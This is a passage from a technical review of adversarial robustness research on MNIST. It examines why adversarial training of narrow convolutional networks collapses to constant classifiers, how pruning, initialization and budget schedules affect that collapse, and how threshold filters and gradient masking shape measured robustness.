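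Ye and colleagues write that they prune every layer by the same ratio, and their definition of scale w includes 64w fully connected units. A network pruned from scale 4 to scale 1 would then keep 64 of its 256 fully connected units and have 13,514 parameters (assuming 5-by-5 filters, as before), the same number as the scale-1 network that failed. But they do not explicitly say what they did to the fully connected layer. If they kept all its units, the pruned networks are considerably larger.

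| Pruned network | Parameters if units were pruned too | Parameters if all units stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 4 to 1 | 13,514 | 53,258 |
| Scale 8 to 1 | 13,514 | 106,250 |
| Scale 16 to 1 | 13,514 | 212,234 |
| Scale 4 to 2 | 52,506 | 104,090 |
| Scale 8 to 2 | 52,506 | 207,258 |

The smaller figures fit the description better. Even if the larger ones are correct, the network pruned from scale 4 to scale 1 reached 89.41% with only 1% more parameters than the scale-2 network that failed, and about a quarter as many as the smallest network that succeeded. The network that reached 92.16%, however, would have about 106,000 parameters, which is between the sizes that the original experiment tested.

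The number of filters is the same on both readings. The original experiment did not settle whether four filters in the first layer were too few to pick out strokes from an attacked image, but a robust network with two filters shows that four are enough.

### Small networks trained from other starting weights

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a scale-1 network could learn without pruning if it started from different random weights. They tried seven ways of choosing the random starting weights, each with three optimization procedures, and ran every combination ten times. In 19 of the 21 combinations the average accuracy was exactly 11.35%. The two exceptions both used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

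- With "Kaiming normal" starting weights, a common method that scales random weights to the size of the layer, the averages were 19.68% natural and 19.02% robust accuracy. One run in ten succeeded.
- With weights from a plain uniform distribution, the averages were 78.86% and 70.47%.

The averages include runs that ended as constant classifiers, so they understate the accuracy of the successful runs. If nine of the Kaiming runs ended at 11.35%, the tenth must have reached 94.7% natural and 88.1% robust accuracy. For the uniform distribution, at most two of the ten runs can have ended as constant classifiers, because three constant runs and seven perfect ones would average only 73.4% natural accuracy. If exactly two did, the other eight averaged 95.7% natural and 85.3% robust accuracy.

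This is more encouraging than Ye and colleagues' conclusion. They called training a small network from scratch extremely difficult, and said the accuracy in the two exceptional cases was much worse than the smallest pruned network's. But they were comparing single pruned networks with averages that include failed runs. On its own, the successful Kaiming run is about as robust as the scale-1 network pruned from scale 16, which reached 87.79%.

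Ordinary adversarial training can therefore produce a robust network at scale 1, and with one choice of starting weights it seems to do so most of the time. Nor does this result depend on what pruning did to the fully connected layer. Two of the methods that failed also draw from a uniform distribution, but set its width according to the size of the layer, so the spread of the starting weights appears to be important. (Ye and colleagues attribute the usual failure to a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still go lower.)

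Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis for natural training. It holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn as well as the whole if they keep their original starting weights. Ye and colleagues gave small networks starting weights inherited from larger ones and then trained them adversarially, without pruning. At scale 1, training failed with weights from each of the four larger networks. At scale 2, it failed with weights from scales 4 and 16, but with weights from scale 8 the network reached 97.36% natural and 90.19% robust accuracy.

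The paper's abstract states that training a small network from scratch, even with inherited weights, "cannot achieve both adversarial robustness and model compression". The one success in seven attempts at scales 1 and 2 contradicts this, though it supports the weaker claim that such training usually fails to achieve both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, repeated the test and blamed the failures on network size. They removed 80% of the weights from a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. The resulting classifier had 11.42% accuracy and gave the same answer for every image, or perhaps almost every image, since no digit makes up exactly 11.42% of the full test set. The same procedure worked on VGG-16, a much larger network.

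However, their version of VGG-16 has about 30 million parameters, so even after losing 80% of them it is bigger than the largest network in the original experiment, and its success is little evidence about small networks. Li and colleagues took their explanation, that adversarial training needs much more capacity, from Mądry and colleagues. The robust networks at scales 1 and 2 are evidence against it as a claim about what small networks can represent, but it may still be right about what makes training unstable, which Li and colleagues also mention.

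*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) explains the disagreement differently. It reports successful lottery tickets for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attributes the different conclusion of Ye and colleagues mostly to their search method. The successful search removed individual weights over several rounds, choosing them from the whole network at once.

### Attacks on the pruned networks

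All these robust accuracies are upper bounds, so their reliability depends on the strength of the attacks. Besides PGD, Ye and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to push the score of some wrong digit above that of the right one. It was no more successful than PGD, and the scale-1 networks pruned from scales 4 and 8 kept 89.63% and 92.33% accuracy against it. Attacked images computed on other networks did even less damage. The network pruned from scale 8 to scale 1 correctly classified at least 93.47% of the images from each of the directly trained networks of scale 4, 8 and 16.

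These attacks all rely on gradients, either from the pruned network or from a similar one. So do the attacks in other early work on the subject. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) lists the attacks used in four studies that combined pruning with adversarial training on MNIST, including the study by Ye and colleagues. The list does not include AutoAttack. One of the four studies, by Wang and colleagues in 2018, also found that heavily pruned networks could be considerably robust, and that removing individual weights allowed more compression than removing filters. But according to Pavlitska and colleagues, it remained unpublished because its experimental evidence was not solid enough.

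Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding test in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*. They took networks that other researchers had made robust, including one for MNIST, and pruned them using only unaltered images. They trained each pruned network to reproduce the probabilities that the original gives for each image, which can transfer the original's robustness to the pruned network.

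Jian and colleagues tested their pruned networks against five attacks, including AutoAttack. They report that their method can remove a large fraction of the weights while matching or exceeding the robustness achieved by earlier pruning methods, including that of Ye and colleagues. These results make it less likely that the robustness of pruned networks in general is an artefact of weak attacks. They do not directly test the networks with two and four filters, because Jian and colleagues removed individual weights, which can leave every layer as wide as before.

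A proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer would be stronger evidence of robustness than surviving any attack. Researchers who seek such proofs often train networks specifically to make them possible. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses an MNIST network of this kind with 166,406 parameters, fewer than the scale-4 network. But its convolutional layers have 16 and 32 filters, twice as many as at scale 4, and it is small mainly because its fully connected layer has only 100 units, so it doesn't test the narrow networks on which ordinary adversarial training fails.

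Stronger attacks would probably lower the pruned networks' accuracy somewhat, but the original jump was also measured with PGD. To restore that jump, a stronger attack would have to reduce the accuracy of the pruned networks at scales 1 and 2 from around 90% to near 11%, while leaving the directly trained network at scale 4 with most of its accuracy.

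## Why adversarial training of small networks stalls

When adversarial training of a small MNIST network fails, the network ends up ignoring the image. Several research groups have looked for the cause in the training process and found ways to prevent the failure, but none recorded what happens inside a small network as it collapses.

### The loss of a constant classifier

A constant classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, at every attack budget. An untrained network starts close to this classifier. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, drew ten random settings of an MNIST network's weights and found an average loss of 2.3029 without an attack and 2.3429 with a budget of 0.3. Training can lower the loss under attack by teaching the network to tell attacked digits apart or by making it react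 less to the image. Reacting less removes the extra 0.04 and leads to the constant classifier.

### The linear case

Call a linear classifier's score in favor of the right answer the margin. As before, the attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (their L1 norm), so with two classes the loss under attack is exactly

ln(1 + exp(−margin + ε‖w‖₁))

The two-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM has the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, which gives the image (0.7, 0.2) a margin of 1.2. Its weights have an L1 norm of 5. Suppose training multiplies the weights and the constant by the same factor.

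| Factor | Loss at budget 0.2 | Loss at budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 1.037 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 3.049 |

At a budget of 0.2, the attack reduces the margin by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, from 1.2 to 0.2, so larger weights lower the loss. At 0.3, it reduces the margin by 1.5, to −0.3. Larger weights then make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, so the best factor is zero. The change happens at a budget of 1.2/5 = 0.24, the image's distance from the decision boundary.

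With more than one image, training could also find a better direction for the weights, but sometimes no direction helps. This happens with the three images used earlier to show why robustness can require a winding boundary, where (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3) are in class A, (0.5, 0.45) is in class B, and the budget is 0.1. The average A image is (0.5, 0.3), so the class averages differ only in the second pixel, by 0.15. The attacker can move each class by 0.1 towards the other, which more than closes the gap. Differentiating the average loss at zero weights shows that a constant is the best linear classifier whenever the budget is at least half the largest pixel difference between the class averages, which is 0.075 here. The best constant gives A a probability of two thirds, for a loss of 0.637. A weight of −10 on the second pixel raises the loss to 0.754, even with the best constant term.

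### The theorem for linear models

Liu and colleagues proved a more general result for linear classifiers with any number of classes, K. The loss is ln K at every budget when all weights are zero, but for any other weights it rises or stays the same as the budget grows, because the attacker has more options. The set of directions in which zero weights are the best choice therefore grows with the budget. Beyond some budget it includes every direction, so the best linear classifier gives the same output for every input.

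Their proof has a gap, because its formula for the critical budget depends on the weights and grows without limit as the weights approach zero. A simpler argument fills it. If the budget is at least as large as the brightest pixel's value, the attacker can set every pixel to zero. Since their linear model has no constant term, every score is then zero and the loss is ln K. On MNIST this takes a budget of 1. So the theorem shows that the constant classifier is optimal at some large budget, but not that it is optimal at 0.3.

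Liu and colleagues point out that the result does not carry over to deep networks, because it relies on the loss being convex in the weights. With a convex loss, if every small step away from zero raises the loss, every large step does too. A network's loss can rise at first and then fall far below its starting value. On the three images, for example, no linear classifier beats a constant classifier, but the network with two hidden ReLU units described earlier classifies all three correctly under attack. Multiplying its output by 200 brings its worst-case loss below 0.007. The constant classifier is therefore not necessarily the best solution for a network, but gradient descent may still end there.

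### Small gradients early in training

A short calculation suggests why gradient descent might stay near the constant classifier. Suppose a network gives all ten digits equal probability, and the digits are equally common. The gradient for the output weights of the digit 7 is then one tenth of the difference between the last hidden layer's average activity over all images and its average activity over images of 7s. An attacker who makes 7s look more like other digits to the network shrinks this difference. The gradient that would move the network away from a constant answer can therefore get weaker as the allowed perturbation grows.

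Liu and colleagues measured gradients during the first 2,000 updates of adversarial training, mainly on CIFAR-10. Under larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less from their starting values, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. The researchers saw the same pattern in the first 500 updates on MNIST, but their standard MNIST network has scale 16, which is wide enough to train. They did not report gradients for the small networks that collapse.

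At the end of training, they found that larger budgets instead came with larger gradients, which did not shrink toward zero. A slight change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, and the gradient then jumps. Liu and colleagues bounded this jump by 2εL, where L measures how strongly the gradient depends on the image. Such jumps make it harder for training to settle into a minimum, but they do not explain why a network would never leave its starting region.

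Step size also matters. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies linear classifiers under L-infinity attacks, where the loss is convex and no neural network is involved. In ordinary training, a large constant step size speeds up convergence. In adversarial training, it can keep the loss high throughout, because some weights oscillate and raise the loss by more than progress on the most useful weight lowers it. The oscillations probably come from the term ε‖w‖₁, which has a kink at zero, so a weight that should be close to zero can jump back and forth across it.

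Networks trained on tasks very different from MNIST can stall in a similar way. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports that when detectors of AI-generated images were trained with PGD at a budget of 8/255, the loss hovered around 0.69. This is ln 2, the loss of a classifier that always gives two classes equal probability. Smaller budgets did not solve the problem. A loss stuck at this level is therefore not specific to narrow networks, and a large budget is not always the cause.

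### Dead layers

A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. No gradient passes through a dead unit, so its own weights stop changing. A layer is dead if all its units are dead.

A single dead layer makes the whole network's output constant. Liu and colleagues explain that the layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning, while the layers after it receive the same zeros for every image. Training can still adjust the biases in those later layers. The output would then come to match the digits' frequencies, and accuracy would be 11.35%, as Ye and colleagues measured in their collapsed networks.

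Adversarial training tends to favor dead units, which always output zero, because an attacker cannot exploit them. A narrow layer has fewer units, so it is more likely to lose all of them. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) calculates this risk for networks with random starting weights. For a given input, each unit has an even chance of outputting zero, so all N units in a layer do so with probability (1/2)ᴺ. The estimated chance that a ten-layer network starts out giving the same output for every input is about 1% with ten units per layer, more than 10% with five, and more than 60% with three. The first layers of the MNIST networks are similarly narrow, with 2, 4 and 8 filters at scales 1, 2 and 4.

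Unlucky initial weights cannot be the main cause on MNIST. Natural training also starts from random weights, and it works at scales 1 and 2, which would be impossible with a dead layer. The layers would have to die during adversarial training. If, for illustration, each filter in the first layer had a 70% chance of dying during a run, independently of the others, the whole layer would die in 49% of runs at scale 1, 24% at scale 2 and 6% at scale 4. Real filters do not die independently because they all face the same attack, so the true failure rate could fall faster or slower with scale.

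Liu and colleagues write that an experiment with small MNIST networks shows that these networks are more likely to have dead layers. However, the experiment's reported results are test errors, not counts of dead units. Dead layers would explain the constant output, but so would the saddle point that Ye and colleagues blamed.

Theorems on very wide networks also suggest that width helps training. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide ReLU network comes close to the best achievable robust loss. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves, for two-layer networks with random starting weights, that training reaches a small robust loss if the width is at least some power of the number of images and pixels. Even if the width had to grow only in proportion to the number of images, MNIST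 would need tens of thousands of units, compared with 256 in the fully connected layer at scale 4. These theorems give conditions under which training succeeds, but they do not prove that it fails in narrower networks.

### Raising the budget gradually

If a large budget traps the network near its starting point, training could begin with a small budget and increase it later. Liu and colleagues set the budget in epoch d (an epoch is one pass through the training images) to

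ε(d) = (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D + ε_min

where D is the length of the schedule. They cap the result at the target budget. On MNIST they used ε_min = 0, ε_max = 0.8 and a target of 0.4, and trained for 100 epochs. The budget is therefore 0.2 after 25 epochs, reaches 0.4 after 50 and then stays there. They also tried a schedule that follows a cosine curve, starting more slowly and reaching 0.4 after about 61 epochs.

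They tested both schedules on small networks with the same layout as those of Ye and colleagues, at a budget of 0.4. With a constant budget, training failed to converge at scales 2 and 4. With either schedule, both sizes trained, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as competitive, though they give the errors only as a plot. The comparison was fair to the constant budget, because they used the learning rate that suited it best, 0.0001. (The learning rate sets the size of the training steps.)

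Ordinary adversarial training works at scale 4 with a perturbation budget of 0.3, but it failed here at 0.4. The width needed for training to work therefore depends on both the budget and the schedule.

Liu and colleagues published exact MNIST figures only for scale 16, where training also succeeds with a constant budget. The figures below are accuracies in percent, converted from the published errors. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients.

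| Budget during training | Natural | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.4 | 98.44 | 91.42 | 89.14 | 80.42 |
| Linear schedule | 98.94 | 93.31 | 91.21 | 82.95 |
| Cosine schedule | 98.92 | 93.36 | 91.54 | 83.22 |

The schedules add about two to three percentage points of robust accuracy and work over a wider range of learning rates. These gains are useful, but they come from a wide network whose training had never stalled.

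Increasing the learning rate gradually was less reliable than increasing the budget gradually. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 10 epochs while keeping the budget at 0.4. With a final rate of 0.0001, the network did worse than with a budget schedule. With 0.0003 or 0.001, some runs did well and others failed to converge. Oversized first steps are therefore probably not the only problem, since a gradual increase in the learning rate should have fixed them.

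Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already used a budget schedule to fix failed runs. Their method minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of training on PGD attacks. This is a harsher target because the bound can exceed the true worst case. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, training got stuck for some random starting weights. All the stuck cases they observed converged when they started the budget at 0.05 and raised it in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs. The network's convolutional layers had 16 and 32 filters, as many as at scale 8, so runs can stall even when these layers are fairly wide.

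### The effect of starting weights

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, trained a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST with the original budget and PGD attack. The starting weights strongly affected adversarial training but made no difference to natural training. Adversarial training converged faster with Xavier initialization, which scales the random weights to the number of connections into and out of each layer. The network reached 91% robust accuracy and lost no natural accuracy, unlike the network in an earlier study, which Raghunathan and colleagues believe had not fully converged. They did not vary the width, so they tested the effect of initialization at only one network size.

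In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that their MNIST network, starting from random weights, could not reduce its training loss when the budget was above about 0.35. At 0.4 they tried Xavier initialization, batches of 16 to 10,000 images, different attack settings and several learning rates, but none of these helped. They also tried ResNet-18, a much larger network, in case the first one lacked capacity, and it failed too. Starting from a naturally trained network did not help either, and Kim and Wang later found the same with small networks at a budget of 0.3.

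Starting from a network already trained at a budget of 0.3 did help. That network had only 15% accuracy against attacks of size 0.4, but after five more epochs of training at 0.4 it had 90%, with 98% natural accuracy. Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch gave a similar 91%. Stronger versions of PGD did not significantly lower the accuracy of the network trained in two stages.

Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. The curve was convex at small budgets, but not at large budgets with random starting weights. It was close to convex between a network trained at 0.3 and the network then trained from it at 0.4. This fits the idea that a large budget puts an obstacle between random weights and robust ones, but the evidence is weak because gradient descent does not follow a straight line and a failed run's final weights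 are not a robust solution.

Training from random weights can succeed at 0.4. The scale-16 network of Liu and colleagues trained at this budget without a schedule. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001 and trained for 100 epochs. Shaeiri and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, and the lowest rate they report trying with Adam was 0.001. The lower learning rate may explain the different outcome, but nobody changed only that setting.

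### Which changes moved the threshold

A change to the training procedure can explain the jump between scales 2 and 4 only if it makes training succeed at a size where it otherwise fails. Liu and colleagues' budget schedules did this at scales 2 and 4. Their scale-2 result also bears on the original experiment, even though they used a budget of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Every perturbation within 0.3 is also within 0.4, so a network is at least as robust at 0.3 as at 0.4. Kim and Wang moved the point of collapse at 0.3 by altering the attack, and Ye and colleagues obtained robust networks at scale 1 by using a different distribution of starting weights.

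The other results are less direct evidence. Wong and Kolter, and Shaeiri and colleagues, fixed failed training runs without varying the width, which shows that training problems can cause failure but not that they cause the jump. The gains at scale 16 and the faster convergence that Raghunathan and colleagues saw came from networks that could already be trained.

None of these experiments identifies the mechanism. A schedule could work by keeping units active, by strengthening the early gradients, or both. The final state of a failed run is not enough to identify the cause, because different causes can lead to the same constant output. *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (2026) gives an example from ordinary training. Some of its networks came to predict every class with equal probability, with gradients close to zero. A record of every training step showed that the failure began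 at the first step, when too high a learning rate produced a huge update to the output layer.

A direct test on MNIST would use networks at scales 1 to 4, including the untested scale 3, with a budget of 0.3 and perhaps twenty sets of starting weights per scale. Half the runs would keep the budget constant, and the other half would vary it on a schedule. Every run would record the same kind of data at each step: the loss, and the gradient and number of live units in each layer.

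If dead layers cause the collapse, some layer in each failed run should lose its last live unit before the loss settles near 2.30. If weak gradients are the cause, every layer should still have live units when the loss settles there. Repeating the runs with leaky ReLUs would help distinguish the two, because these units pass on a small fraction of negative sums instead of zero and so cannot die in this way. Training at scales 1 and 2 should then succeed much more often if dead layers are the cause, and about as rarely as before if they are not.

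## What robust accuracy on MNIST measures

In the 2017 experiment, robust accuracy jumps from 11.35% to roughly 90%. The lower figure is exact, but the upper one was measured under 40-step PGD, and a stronger attack might lower it. Even if stronger attacks don't lower it, it may be due more to MNIST's black and white pixels than to the size of the network.

### Later attacks on the 2017 network

Mądry and colleagues attacked their scale-16 network with longer versions of PGD. They also restarted the attack from new random points and counted an image as misclassified if any of the runs succeeded.

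| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 |

For their public attack contest, Madry and colleagues trained a second network of the same size from a different random seed and released its weights in October 2017. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts reduced that network's accuracy to 89.62%. The lowest accuracy on the leaderboard is 88.00%, from an attack that Siyuan Yi submitted in August 2021. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), reduces the network's accuracy to 88.50%.

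Accuracy fell by about 5 points from the first PGD figure to the lowest one on the leaderboard. A correction of this size cannot remove the jump. The later attacks targeted scale 16, but if the scale-4 network of Ye and colleagues lost as much, its accuracy would drop from 91% to 86%, and the jump would shrink from 80 points to 75. Even a loss three times as large would leave its accuracy at about 76%.

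AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of another MNIST defence much further, from a reported 64.25% to zero. On the 2017 network, AutoAttack's random-search method, Square Attack, reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while its best gradient-based method reduced it only to 90.57%. This is unusual, because an attack that ignores gradients is normally weaker. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack was weaker by almost 9 points. Something about the MNIST network makes its gradients less useful to an attacker.

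### Threshold filters

Mądry and colleagues looked at the weights of two robust scale-16 networks. Each network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, where α and β are constants. It outputs zero for any pixel below β/α, so an attacker who changes a pixel but keeps it below that value doesn't change the output. The first layer therefore outputs three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

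Two thresholding filters are enough to cancel perturbations of pure black and white pixels. For a perturbation budget of 0.3, the filters can be ReLU(x − 0.3) and ReLU(x − 0.7), with the next layer subtracting the second from the first.

| Original pixel | Range under attack | First filter | Second filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
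| 0.5 (grey) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 |

The difference is always 0 for a black pixel and always 0.4 for a white one, so the attack cannot change it for either. The attacker can move the difference over a quarter of its full range for a nearly black or nearly white pixel, and over all of it for a mid-grey one. Most grey pixels lie along the edges of the strokes, so that is where an attack can still do damage.

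The large networks used only three of the 32 filters in their first layer. Scale 2 has four filters there, and scale 1 has two, which is enough for this example. A shortage of threshold filters therefore does not explain why small networks collapsed. It may be harder to learn the thresholds in training than to fit them in a small network. The filters start out random, so perhaps a narrow network starts with too few candidates. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would fit the success of pruning.

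The rest of the network matters too. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD made the resulting networks misclassify every test image. They do not describe these networks in detail. One likely reason for the failure is that natural training does not push the later layers to ignore grey pixels, which the attacker still controls.

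But thresholding alone can sometimes help. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a convolutional network. This network kept 64% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 without adversarial training. The smallest successful perturbation they found for each test image had a median size of 0.34, the same as for the 2017 network.

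### Thresholds and the amount of training data

A network can also fail to be robust because it was trained on too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared two artificial problems, each with two classes and d pixels.

In the first problem, the average image is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and each example adds Gaussian noise to its class average. The length of θ is √d, and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Every learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples to learn a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε. With fewer, its expected robust error is close to one half, no better than a constant classifier's. In the proof, the attacker shifts each class by the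 best estimate of θ that the training examples allow. After the shift, those examples no longer help to tell the classes apart. The bound covers every classifier, so a larger network does not help.

In the second problem, every pixel is −1 or 1 and agrees with a fixed class pattern slightly more than half of the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first replaces each pixel by its sign needs only one, because a perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change any sign. (Black and white are 2 apart on this scale, so a budget of 1 here corresponds to 0.5 on MNIST.)

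MNIST resembles the second problem. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). At a budget of 0.3, these are the pair in the table above. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1, adding this layer with no other change to the network or its training gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The smaller budget may explain why thresholds worked here when those of Mądry and colleagues had failed. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values, the same layer made no noticeable difference.

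Schmidt and colleagues point out that the original network could have learned these filters itself, so fixing them only reduces its capacity. The network with fixed filters still gave better results, so on MNIST, building in the right features can improve robustness without any increase in capacity.

### Robust accuracy on altered digits

If robustness on MNIST depends on nearly binary pixels, it should fall when the digits become greyer. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made several versions of MNIST that people read equally easily. In one, they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. In others, they smoothed the digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the larger of the old and new values, which surrounds the strokes with a grey halo. They trained and tested separate networks on each version with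 a perturbation budget of 0.3.

Natural training gave 98.5% to 99.3% accuracy on all versions. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 98.1% on the rounded digits, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones, while natural accuracy stayed near 98% or above. Smoothing made robustness much harder to achieve, even though it barely changed the task for a naturally trained network.

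One of two simple explanations that Ding and colleagues tested is that grey pixels give the attacker more room, because a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one only darker. Their measurements of this room imply that at least 64 of the 784 pixels in an average test image are neither pure black nor pure white. But when they let the attacker push pixels below 0 or above 1, accuracy on the original digits stayed at 95.1%, so the extra room did not matter. This result is expected if the network uses threshold filters, since a filter that outputs zero for a black pixel also outputs zero for a pixel at −0.3.

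The other explanation was that smoothing brings different digits closer together. To test this, they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was 98.6% on the low-contrast digits and 91.3% on the smoothed ones. The low-contrast pixels still had only two values, about 0.09 and 0.91. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the lower value to at most 0.39 and reduce the higher one to no less than 0.61, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them.

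Similar changes had similar effects on other images. Pushing the pixels of CIFAR-10 towards 0 and 1 raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%, though natural accuracy after adversarial training fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. A robust network reached 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 86.6% on black and white outlines of the same clothes.

Ding and colleagues also varied the width of their MNIST networks. Their standard network has the same layout as the scale-16 network in the 2017 experiment, and they multiplied the number of channels in each layer by factors from one eighth to four. Robust accuracy on the test set, in percent, is listed below by the equivalent 2017 scale.

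| Digits | Scale 2 | Scale 4 | Scale 8 | Scale 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | 94.5 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Original | 87.1 | 89.9 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| Smoothed over 3 pixels | 75.7 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Smoothed over 6 pixels | 59.3 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 87.6 |

There is no jump between scales 2 and 4. The smallest network reached 87.1% on the original digits and trained successfully on all nine versions of MNIST. Ye and colleagues, and Kim and Wang, had both obtained a constant classifier at this scale with ordinary adversarial training.

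It is unclear whether Ding and colleagues also shrank the fully connected layer. If they did, their smallest network has 52,506 parameters (assuming 5-by-5 filters), the same number as the scale-2 network that failed in 2017. In that case, ordinary adversarial training works at scale 2, and the position of the jump depends on details of the training code. If they kept all 1,024 units, their smallest network has about 414,000 parameters, twice as many as scale 4. In that case, convolutional layers with only four and eight filters are enough if the fully connected layer is large.

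Ding and colleagues say they followed the training settings of Mądry and colleagues, so the reason for the different outcome is unclear. Different starting weights are one possible explanation, since Ye and colleagues found that starting weights could determine whether a scale-1 network learned anything.

Width also mattered more when the digits were greyer. Going from scale 2 to scale 16 added 3.6 points of robust accuracy on the rounded digits, 8 on the originals and 28 on the digits smoothed over 6 pixels. The pattern is not entirely regular, as the smallest network did better on the most heavily smoothed digits, with 71.7%. Widening the network seems to help most where simple thresholds help least. On the original digits, the smallest network had almost the same robust accuracy on training and test images, so it was failing to fit the attacked training images. Networks wider than scale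 16 fitted more than 99% of them but did no better on the test set.

### Other measures of perturbation size

The threshold trick is specific to the L-infinity norm. Two other common measures let an attacker concentrate the changes on a few pixels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Schott and colleagues attacked the released 2017 network and a naturally trained one under all three measures.

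| Budget | Robust 2017 network (%) | Naturally trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 88 | 0 |
| L2, 1.5 | 35 | 8 |
| L0, 12 pixels | 0 | 19 |

Changing four pixels or fewer fooled the robust network on half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Changing a black pixel to white moves its value far past any threshold, and a network that has learned to rely on thresholds may react strongly.

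The L2 result contradicts Mądry and colleagues, who had used PGD to measure "quite good accuracy" for the same kind of network even at an L2 budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's answers, not its gradients. The median L2 perturbation needed to fool the network was above 5 in the 2017 paper, but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 88% under an L2 version of PGD and 37% under the Boundary Attack.

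This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because an attacker following its gradients does not find the errors that exist. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced it to the threshold filters. ReLU(x − 0.3) has zero slope at a black pixel, so according to the gradient, brightening the pixel has no effect. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 could turn two black pixels white, an L2 change of √2, or about 1.41, but PGD has no gradient to follow toward that change. Tramèr and Boneh found that the loss looks like a step function, flat until the pixel crosses the threshold.

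Their own network, trained against L-infinity attacks, kept only 11.3% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, barely above the 8.5% of a naturally trained network. A network trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together (L1 adds up the absolute changes) again learned thresholds. It appeared robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks but kept only about half of its accuracy when gradient-free attacks were added. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports masked gradients in many MNIST networks trained against several norms.

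Tramèr and Boneh think the L-infinity figure is genuine, and the threshold filters support this view. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker cannot raise a black pixel past a threshold at 0.3, so a flat gradient there hides no possible attack. It can hide one at a dark grey pixel with a value of 0.1, where the gradient is also zero but the attacker can raise the value to 0.4. This probably explains why random search beats gradient attacks on MNIST, but only by two points. Such masking matters much less here than in the L2 case, where it concealed errors on half of the test images.

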